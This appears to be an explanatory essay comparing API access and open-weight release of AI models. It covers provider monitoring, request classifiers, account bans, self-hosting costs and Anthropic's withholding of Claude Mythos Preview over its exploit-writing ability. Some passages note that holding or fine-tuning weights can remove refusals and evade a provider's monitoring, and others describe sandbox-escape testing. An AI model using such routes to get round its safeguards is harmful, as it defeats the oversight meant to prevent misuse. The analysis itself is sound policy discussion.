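# Why some AI models have no public API, and why some users run released models themselves

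## What an API lets a developer control, and what holding the weights changes

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a set of very large files. These files contain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference.

A developer with a finished model has three broad options. It can keep the weights to itself and sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and get outputs back. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model "open-weight". Or it can do neither. OpenAI and Anthropic sold API access to their best-known models, while Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek published those of DeepSeek v3.

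A developer that offers a model through an API is involved in every request for as long as the model is on sale, but if it publishes the weights, its involvement can end once a user downloads them.

### One request through an API

A small software firm that wants to build a product on certain OpenAI models may first have to verify its identity. Under *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for business records, a tax number and an original government ID with a matching selfie, and may screen the applicant for risk. If OpenAI rejects the application, the firm keeps the access it already had. When the ID check appeared in April 2025, Rimjhim Singh reported in *Business Standard* that OpenAI's stated purpose was to reduce unsafe use.

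The firm's request then reaches OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI logs it to monitor for abuse. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, these logs may include the prompt, the response and the results of automated classifiers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. A customer can apply for "zero data retention", but OpenAI decides who gets it and reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models.

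Anthropic has stricter data retention rules for its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos families. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires data from these models to be kept for at least 30 days, on the grounds that some misuse can only be detected across many requests. Customers who buy access through another company's cloud must also share data. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Fable 5 is listed as unavailable until the customer agrees to share data with the model's provider. Anthropic makes temporary exceptions for some businesses, and it is phasing in a scheme that lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud.

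The provider can also refuse a request. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay a suspicious response while it runs further checks, and if the response fails them, the user gets no text. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request about virology or malware normally goes to a weaker model. API customers have to set up that fallback themselves; otherwise the model stops.

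These blocks also affect legitimate users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes them as intentionally broad and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to a weaker model. It also reports that some testers withheld their private questions rather than let Anthropic store them.

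The provider can also cap the volume of requests. A cap limits how much harm one account can do, and it makes distillation slower. (Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities.)

The provider can also replace or retire the model itself. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, six months after announcing it. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, though safety or compliance concerns can shorten that, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. Shutting down a base model also shuts down any versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data.

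Providers email customers when they retire a model, but may not tell them about other changes. In the system card for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic described measures to make the model less effective for people building rival frontier models, and added that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Although Anthropic had disclosed the practice in general terms, a customer who got a disappointing answer could not tell whether the model was weak at the task or the provider had weakened it. Researchers objected, and on 11 June 2026 Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly go to a weaker model instead, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026).

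Finally, the provider can cut the customer off. If a firm's traffic repeatedly crosses OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, the firm gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. If the firm attaches a stable identifier to each end user, OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* reserves similar powers to warn, throttle, suspend or terminate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. The ban total is hard to interpret because the report doesn't break it down by offence, and the possible grounds range from dangerous misuse to logging in from an unsupported country.

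### What changes with the weights in hand

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this kind of arrangement and set out the rationale for it, with OpenAI's GPT-3 API as an early example. The developer lets people use a model without giving them the model itself. This takes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the system, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. Use controls offer little protection on their own, because anyone who can retrain a model can train the refusals out of it.

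Developers who publish part of a system and hold back the dangerous part tend not to prevent the harm. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive outputs, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. The release produced no text as it came, but users who found a substitute for the missing code online could get all of the model's outputs, including the offensive ones.

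Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, whether to run ten instances of the model or to give the files to a friend, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, stress that a mistaken release anywhere creates a risk everywhere, indefinitely.

Someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model on any data. API providers sometimes sell fine-tuning too, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can override safeguards even in a model whose weights stay private. But the provider can end the service. OpenAI is closing its self-serve version, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs.

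Researchers also want to study a model's internals. With the weights, they can examine how individual parts of the network behave or remove a layer to see what breaks. Shevlane suggested that API providers could offer some of this access without releasing the weights, for instance by running a researcher's analysis tool on the private model and sending back the results. The provider would still choose the researchers and the tools.

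Someone who hosts a model locally also keeps access to the same version and does not depend on an outside company, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. The model can run without a network connection, which matters for machines such as self-driving cars that cannot count on having one. Nobody else sees the prompts, which helps organisations with sensitive records but also people producing harmful material.

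Open-weight models usually come with a licence, which can forbid uses that are technically possible, but it is hard to enforce against someone the developer cannot see. Developers can also try to lock a downloadable model, for example by encrypting the weights so that it performs well only with a secret key. Shevlane reviewed several such methods and still called control over local copies an uphill struggle.

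One objection to structured access is that it lets a few companies decide who may use what, when they have a commercial interest in the answer. Shevlane replies that publishing weights gives people the freedom to use the technology but not a say in how others use it. Sharing that say would require governments or independent bodies to set the rules of access. This seems right, but it addresses citizens' concerns better than customers'. A company that fears losing its supplier, or having the product it relies on change, may want exactly the freedom that published weights provide.

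### Between the API and the open download

By early 2023 developers had tried enough arrangements for Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, to lay them out as six levels:

- fully closed;
- staged release;
- hosted access, such as a chat window;
- API access;
- downloadable weights;
- fully open, with training data and code included.

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the standard example of staged release. In 2019 the company released four sizes of the model over nine months while it studied the risks. Solaiman also treats gating, which means selecting who can use a model, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download.

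Gating works much better on an API than on a download. On an API, the developer can vet users and revoke their access. OpenAI sells some cybersecurity capabilities this way, through the Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers described in its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, and Anthropic limits its Mythos models to approved partners. A gated download is less secure because an approved researcher can send the files to a colleague. Solaiman still considers the gate a worthwhile barrier, though an unreliable one. Staged releases can leak too. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion on its own servers first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

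Third-party hosts, which run someone else's open-weight model and sell API access to it, occupy another middle position. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 had an API only from such hosts, while DeepSeek v3 also had one from its developer. Hosts differ from cloud companies that resell a closed model, as Amazon does with Claude. Amazon's customers remain under Anthropic's rules, whereas a Llama host's customers deal with the host, which can log requests, refuse them and close accounts just as a developer can.

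| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who can log requests | Can the developer end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access by API | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| API in general availability | The developer | The developer, and any reselling cloud | Yes |
| Download on approval | The developer and approved users | Each user | Not reliably, since copies remain |
| Open weights, third-party host | Anyone | The host | No, but the host can |
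| Open weights, run independently | Anyone | The user | No |

Kembery and colleagues think that a single scale from closed to open can mislead, because it suggests that uses and risks increase together as a model becomes more open. They prefer to ask which groups get which kind of access to which parts of a model. For example, a single point on the scale can't describe a model that outside auditors can inspect but the public can only query.

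### Released is not the same as usable

Some people may be unable to use a model even when it is free to download. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on resources (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, interfaces and licences) and utility (for instance, whether the model handles the user's language).

Running a large model yourself takes expensive hardware. According to early-2025 figures, the largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, even with its weights stored at reduced precision. At about $25,000 each, eight chips cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original precision, and with the longest inputs the model accepts, it needs twelve. Renting avoids the upfront cost, but the renter pays by the hour, while an API customer usually pays for the text processed. Small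 models need much less hardware, and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer.

### Why people run a model independently

Running a model independently means downloading its weights and running them on a rented or owned server. This is enough trouble that most people who want a model's outputs have good reason to use someone else's API. Those who don't generally either want a model that has no API or find that the existing APIs do not serve their purpose.

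A developer may not offer an API because it wants to limit diffusion, the spread of a model or its abilities to other actors, or because it has no interest in providing wider access. For example, a research team that trained a model for a paper may not want to run a service. A developer that fears diffusion will normally withhold the weights too, so users have nothing to download unless somebody leaks the weights, steals them or trains a similar model. A developer that is just not interested in running a service may well post the weights.

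Startups and malicious actors are among those who turn away from existing APIs that don't meet their needs. Startups want to scale up by training and deploying their own models, and it is hard to rely on a provider that can retire the base model or end fine-tuning. Malicious actors don't want to be tracked. A provider may refuse their requests, and even the requests it allows leave a record, which it may keep with a copy of a passport.

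Some cases fall between the two situations. Claude Mythos 5.2 has an API for Anthropic's approved partners but effectively none for everyone else. Once a model's weights are public, a third-party host can also offer an API that the developer never built. That may be enough for a startup, which can switch hosts if one raises its prices, but it is little help to a criminal if the host keeps logs.

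## BLOOM and the GPT-3 API: what running a model independently costs

When a user can get similar outputs from an API or from a downloaded model, the choice depends partly on price. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 series of case studies on how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread, was an early attempt to compare the costs of the two options.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and sold access to it through an API, but did not release the weights. Two models of about the same size became available for download in 2022. Meta built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3 and gave the weights to researchers who applied and had relevant publications, a group of perhaps 1,000 people. Two months later, BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released BLOOM and let anyone download it. Both models probably scored about two percentage points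 lower than GPT-3 on average across standard tests.

### The 2022 estimates

To run BLOOM, a user needed enough GPUs (the chips that do the computing) to hold all 329 GB of weights in memory. A server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs had 640 GB of memory, and one cloud company rented out such servers for $10 an hour each to customers who committed to at least three months.

Running day and night, that server could generate about 200 million tokens a day for $240. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word, so this came to about 150 million words. OpenAI charged $0.02 per thousand tokens for GPT-3, so the same amount of text cost $4,000 through the API, about 17 times as much.

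This comparison favors the server because it assumes the user has work for it every hour of the day. The server costs $240 a day even if the user needs only a tenth of the text.

Rethink Priorities also estimated the cost of a disinformation campaign that produces as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year. Running BLOOM on rented servers would cost about $160,000 (with a 90% interval of $88,000 to $260,000). Using the GPT-3 API would cost about $1.9 million, assuming OpenAI allowed it. These figures exclude wages for the roughly five software developers and five machine-learning engineers the campaign would also need. Their wages were guessed at $250,000, more than the estimate for the servers.

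Estimates like these depend heavily on the hardware. In 2021, Buchanan and colleagues estimated that the same volume of text would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, about a hundred times the BLOOM figure. They seem to have assumed older chips and weights that took up twice the memory. Those assumptions would explain a twelvefold gap, but probably not the full hundredfold one.

The researcher who made the BLOOM estimates had also claimed that even the largest worthwhile deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about $2.6 million, or 20% of the cost of developing the model. In February 2023 the researcher reversed this claim, saying that for the most commercially successful models, companies use much more computing power to serve users than to develop the model. Facebook, for example, had reported that inference took about 70% of the power capacity of its AI infrastructure. The mistake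 was mainly about how much people would use these models, so it doesn't affect the daily price of one server. The researcher still thought development was the bigger barrier, because a developer has to pay for a training run up front but can add servers as customers arrive.

### How many people could do it

One estimate is that about 5,000 people in the world could run BLOOM independently, with a 90% interval of 100 to 45,000. The calculation starts with two million computer science graduates in the US workforce and scales that number by population to about 48 million worldwide. The estimate assumes that the job requires someone from the top 1% of these graduates, working full-time for three months, and that 1% of that group know enough machine learning. That leaves about 4,800 people.

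The lower bound comes from the 73 infrastructure engineers counted in the case studies. The upper bound comes from BLOOM's page, which showed about 15,000 downloads in one month, when the model had been out for three months. The central estimate is less well supported because both of the 1% figures were guesses, and changing either one to 10% raises it to about 48,000.

One commenter called the estimate a serious underestimate. They had run Galactica-120B, a somewhat smaller model, in about five hours for about $10. The objection is strong because three months of full-time work is about a hundred times as long. However, getting a model to answer some prompts is easier than keeping a server at full output all day, which is the basis for the $240 figure. The commenter also agreed that far fewer people would be interested in doing it. The author guessed that between 10 and 1,000 people would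 ever learn to run BLOOM independently and use it for something.

Getting started has become easier since then. Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* gives a single command that downloads and serves a compressed version of Mistral Large 4, a model six times the size of BLOOM. Finding a machine with enough memory is now the harder part. According to CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026), even a version compressed to about two bits per parameter needs around 512 GB of memory on an Apple computer.

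### The break-even volume

At some daily volume, renting the server and using the API cost the same:

break-even volume = daily cost of the server ÷ API price per token

For BLOOM, the break-even volume is the $240 daily cost of renting the server divided by the API price of $0.00002 per token, or 12 million tokens a day. The server could produce 200 million, so renting broke even at 6% utilisation, the share of the server's capacity that the user needed. Adding one engineer at $100,000 a year raises the daily cost to about $514 and the break-even utilisation to about 13%.

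These percentages represent a lot of text, since 12 million tokens a day is about nine million words, or roughly a hundred novels. The GPT-3 API was cheaper for a user who needed less than that.

If the API price falls, the break-even volume rises. If that volume exceeds the server's maximum output, renting the server costs more than using the API, even at full capacity.

### The same sum for Mistral Large 4

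Mistral Large 4 is a useful modern example because it is very large and its developer, the French company Mistral, also sells API access to it. Mistral lists it at 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The model uses only about 49 billion of them for any one token, but the server has to hold them all because the next token may use different ones.

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. At one byte each, Large 4 takes about 1.05 TB. Mistral also publishes a version that stores most parameters in half a byte. Storing all of them that way would take 525 GB, but some layers keep the higher precision, so the files take up 610 GB, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026). The server also needs memory for each request it is processing.

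Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 GPUs. A standard server has eight B200s with 1,440 GB of memory in total, which leaves more room for serving many requests at once. The one-byte version needs eight newer B300s or sixteen older H200s.

Cline's *how to save millions by self hosting llms* puts the rental price of a B200 at about $4 an hour, so renting eight costs about $768 a day. The closest comparison for throughput is Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200*, each GPU processed 3,449 tokens a second while every user received 50 tokens a second. The test used eight input tokens for each output token. At that rate, eight GPUs would process about 2.4 billion tokens a day.

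Current APIs charge less for input than for output, so the table below averages the two prices in the same eight-to-one ratio. Mistral's API charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. The closed models in the table are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The cloud consultancy DoiT gives their list prices as $3 and $15 for Sonnet 5 and $5 and $25 for Opus 5. The last row is hypothetical.

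| API that the server would replace | Average price per million tokens | Break-even volume per day | Utilisation needed | Utilisation with one engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $7.22 | 106 million | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $4.33 | 177 million | 7% | 10% |
| Large 4 from Mistral | $0.86 | 898 million | 38% | 51% |
| Large 4 from a host at half Mistral's price | $0.43 | 1.8 billion | 75% | Over 100% |

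The comparison with a closed API gives a result close to BLOOM's in 2022. But it overstates the case for renting a server, because anyone satisfied with Large 4 could also buy access to it from Mistral. The models are not equally good, either. In 78% of the blind code comparisons that Mistral itself published, human graders preferred the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4.

The percentages also depend on the assumed rental and API prices. Against Mistral's API, the break-even utilisation falls to about 24% at SemiAnalysis's retail rental price of $2.60 an hour, and rises to 56% at $6, the figure Cline uses to be cautious. Mistral's current prices appear to be temporarily discounted, since its model page lists them next to figures twice as high. Without the discount, the user would need 19% utilisation to break even.

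Throughput is the least certain number. Lambda, a cloud company, measured 7,046 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6 on a server with eight B200s and 32 simultaneous requests, about a quarter of the rate in the table. In a full day, that server would process tokens worth about $600 at Mistral's prices, less than the $768 rent. The same tokens would cost about $3,300 at Sonnet 5's prices, so the server would still be cheaper than that closed API above about 23% utilisation. Throughput also depends on how much text each request contains. Across the range of request lengths it considers, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the chips in its analysis could serve a total of 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6.

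Digital Matters is more pessimistic about renting, calculating that a server would have to produce 17,000 output tokens a second, around the clock, to match the cost of Mistral's API. That implies a rent of about $3,100 a day, four times the cost at $4 per GPU-hour. The calculation also leaves out the API's charge for input, which is more than two thirds of the bill in the eight-to-one example. Its conclusion that most organisations should use the API still seems right, though the API's cost advantage is smaller than the calculation suggests.

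### Why a host can undercut a lone user

To generate a token, a GPU has to fetch the relevant weights from memory, which takes up much of its time. It can use the same fetch to produce the next token for many users at once. Serving more users together therefore adds a lot of output at very little extra cost, until the GPU reaches its limits.

Handling more requests at once greatly reduces the cost of each token. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens cost $0.77 on B200 GPUs handling about two requests at a time, and $0.13 with about 204. Part of the sixfold difference pays for speed, since each user gets faster answers when fewer users share the GPUs. A host with even more customers can use a rack of 72 linked GPUs, which lowered the cost to $0.06 with about 1,200 simultaneous requests. The rack saved almost nothing at low volumes, so it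 would not help a small company.

A host can also keep its servers busy for more of the day. A company whose programmers all work in one time zone needs enough GPUs for mid-afternoon and still pays for them overnight. According to aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), published by a benchmarking project at the research institute imec, companies that serve models to their own developers typically use 15–22% of their GPU capacity, and even well-run deployments rarely exceed 25–35%. At 20%, the Large 4 server in the table is cheaper than both Claude APIs but more expensive than Mistral's. Automated agents that work overnight could increase GPU use.

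Competition pushes hosts to pass some of these savings on. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from a firm that sells data on GPU prices, reports that several popular open-weight models each had 18 to 22 providers in September 2026. The most expensive provider charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model. Some of the cheap offers may use more heavily compressed weights or be less reliable.

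Large 4 may attract fewer hosts because, as CodeReport Global notes, its licence requires companies that sell access to the model to get a separate commercial licence from Mistral. This gives Mistral some protection against other companies selling access to its model for less.

### What studies of real workloads found

aistack ran the same 64 programming tasks through commercial APIs and on its own and rented servers. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that needed eight B200s, solved about as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.8 (63.3% against 62.5%). The whole set cost $98 through Anthropic's API, $92 through the API for GLM-5.2, and $71 on a rented server at full load. On a purchased server it cost $14, with the price spread over five years and no allowance for electricity or maintenance.

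From this, aistack concludes that a server needs only 15% utilisation to beat the leading APIs. That holds for a purchased server, since $14 is about 15% of $92. aistack also applies the figure to rented servers, but by its own numbers a rented server costs $71 for the tasks and has to be busy about 73% of the time to match Anthropic's price.

This is far above the 4–7% in the table for Large 4, probably because of the type of work. Coding agents send the model a long history with every request, which slows the server down. GLM-5.2 produced only about 175 output tokens a second in total, while Kimi K2.6 produced 1,408 in Lambda's test. API providers also give a large discount on "cached" input, which is text the model has already processed. Cached text can make up to 98% of a coding agent's input.

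Cached input also explains aistack's result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller open-weight model. DeepSeek's API completed the tasks for $2.13, while a rented server cost $7.19 even at full load. A purchased server would have to stay 89% busy for five years to break even. Renting was cheaper for Qwen3.6, which fits on one GPU, at $1.62 compared with $57.67 for the API. But that API offered no discount for cached input, and the model solved only 37% of the tasks.

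Servers at full load are also slow. When eight people used GLM-5.2 at once, it already took three times as long per task as Claude. A company that wants faster responses has to leave some capacity unused, which raises its cost per task.

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated how many months a purchased server takes to pay for itself. Kimi-K2 needed sixteen A100s costing $240,000 in total, which took from 8.7 months to pay for themselves when compared with Claude 4 Opus to 69.3 months when compared with GPT-5. For models small enough to run on a $2,000 graphics card, the card paid for itself within about three months.

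These estimates assume that the server runs at full capacity throughout working hours, and they leave out staff costs, which change the answer for large models. The tokens that the Kimi-K2 server produces in a month would cost about $3,600 from GPT-5, while an engineer at $100,000 a year costs over $8,000 a month. If the server took up even half of that engineer's time, it would never pay for itself. API prices have also fallen since 2025. Claude Opus 5 costs a third as much per token as Claude 4 Opus did, which lengthens the payback period from 8.7 months to about 26.

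### Do most users still choose APIs?

The person who made the BLOOM estimates expected most people to keep using APIs, even for models they could download. An API provider handles setup and maintenance. Even BLOOM had an API, from Hugging Face, the company that hosted its weights.

This still seems to be true. Falconer (2026) writes in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate business use, although spending is gradually shifting towards open-weight models. Businesses may not be running these models themselves, since they can buy access from the hosts that Ornn counted. Ornn also found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model, bought from a host, completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. A company can therefore get most of the savings without renting GPUs. None of these sources gives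 the number of users who run models independently, so the evidence is indirect.

The minimum cost of running a large model is enough to rule out most users. Cline advises companies against running a trillion-parameter model themselves unless they already spend at least $35,000 a month on API access to it, because the model won't fit on a smaller server. At $4 per GPU-hour, the threshold is about $23,000 a month. Even above that threshold, aistack and Digital Matters recommend self-hosting mainly to organisations that need control over their data.

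## Claude Mythos Preview: access withheld because of possible misuse

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It said it would not offer the model to the public, mainly because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic also kept the weights private, so nobody else could run the model independently.

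### The decision in April

Before its staff began using an early version of the model widely on 24 February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's internal systems. It had not done this for any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes the review.

On 7 April Anthropic published the card and launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model only for defensive cybersecurity work. The partners included AWS, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

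Anthropic says in a footnote to the card that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The policy is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developer's intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic judged that these risks remained low, and it assessed cyberattacks in a separate chapter. The company could therefore presumably reverse the decision without breaking its own rules.

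### What the model could do

An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that makes an attack possible, and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Earlier Claude models were already good at finding vulnerabilities but rarely managed to write exploits.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, turned flaws it had found in the web browser Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made this task into a standard test in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. According to the system card, the test consists of 250 attempts.

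The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone could not have taken over an ordinary user's machine. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

Mythos Preview also found flaws that nobody had reported before. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Willison looked up the fix in OpenBSD's public code and confirmed that the surrounding lines were 27 years old.

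Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run code on someone else's machine and had a working exploit the next morning. This may be the most worrying result, because it suggests that attackers would need much less expertise.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It also took over a simulated company network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

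No one defended the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. Other outside testers, whose results appear in the system card, found that the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

### The argument for delay

According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also help the model fix flaws. Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack. Because attackers and defenders need the same skill, a developer can't easily train a model that is excellent at programming but useless to hackers.

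Anthropic could instead sell the model and block harmful requests, but a request to find flaws in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from an attacker. Anthropic's monitoring separates three kinds of use: requests that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; exploit development, which is sometimes legitimate but could do serious harm; and vulnerability searches, which are usually legitimate. A filter that blocked all three would make the model useless for security work, while one that allowed vulnerability searches would also help attackers.

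Anthropic avoided this problem with Glasswing partners by vetting the organisations. It monitored their cybersecurity requests but did not block them. It needed a filter for the general public, and it wrote in its 22 May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, that no company had yet built strong enough safeguards.

Delaying release also gives defenders time. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities it had found. If attackers had got the model that day, they could have searched for the same flaws while nearly all were still unfixed.

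Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use such models to fix code before releasing it. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers. Fuzzers did help them, but are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues are more worried about the period before defenders catch up.

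This argument only works if defenders use the extra time well and nobody else releases a similar model in the meantime.

### What the partners found

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious levels. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

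Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how many serious vulnerabilities had reached each stage by 22 May.

| Stage | Serious vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
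| Patched | 75 |

The number reported includes some that Anthropic passed on without checking, because maintainers had asked for them directly.

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious vulnerabilities they knew about, partly because they normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time remained. Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had made without announcing them. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counts 97 fixes for 1,596 vulnerabilities, a lower rate for a larger set of reports.

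Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Giving more organisations access to Mythos Preview may therefore not have been the best way to speed up repairs, because many of them may have needed people to check and install fixes more than they needed a better model.

### From 50 partners to general availability

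On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. The new group included companies in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

Vetted access reached very few of the organisations that might need it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, the project covered about 0.1% of them.

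In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company chose that time because it felt more confident in its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

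These statements are hard to reconcile unless the safeguards were nearly ready on 2 June or Anthropic accepted less precise ones than it wanted. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Penn as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so the filter would catch some legitimate scientific and security work.

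Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, an updated version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic released to its existing partners on the same day. The main difference was that Fable fell back to a weaker model, then Claude Opus 4.8, for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. In early data, at least 95% of Fable sessions never used this fallback. That figure is probably unrepresentative of security researchers and biologists, who would trigger the fallback much more often than other users.

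This arrangement has continued, apart from an interruption in June, when a US export order led Anthropic to suspend both models. Anyone can buy access to Claude Fable 5.2, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Security teams and life scientists can apply through separate programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic therefore still withholds particular uses of the model while selling access for others.

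### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it couldn't serve enough customers. The best evidence for this is a draft blog post that Anthropic published by accident, in which it called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and wrote that the model would have to become "much more efficient before any general release", as The Information reported.

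Anthropic was also struggling to serve its existing customers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company had suffered a series of outages and introduced usage caps at peak hours. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*, the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. Officials were concerned about security and also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

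Anthropic's circumstances had changed somewhat by the time it released Fable 5. In May, Fortune reported a $4 billion deal that would make Elon Musk the company's "data landlord". Fable 5 also cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. It may have been cheaper to run, or Anthropic may have accepted a smaller profit.

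An Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But the spokesperson was responding to a report about adding more partners, which would take far less capacity than a general release. Anthropic has also said more broadly that the restriction was purely about safety, according to Lee's *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026).

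"Purely" seems too strong, given the leaked draft. Even without security concerns, Anthropic would probably have had to delay a general release or charge a very high price. However, a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic still restricts Mythos 5.2, which should cost about as much to serve per request as Fable 5.2.

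### Was it publicity?

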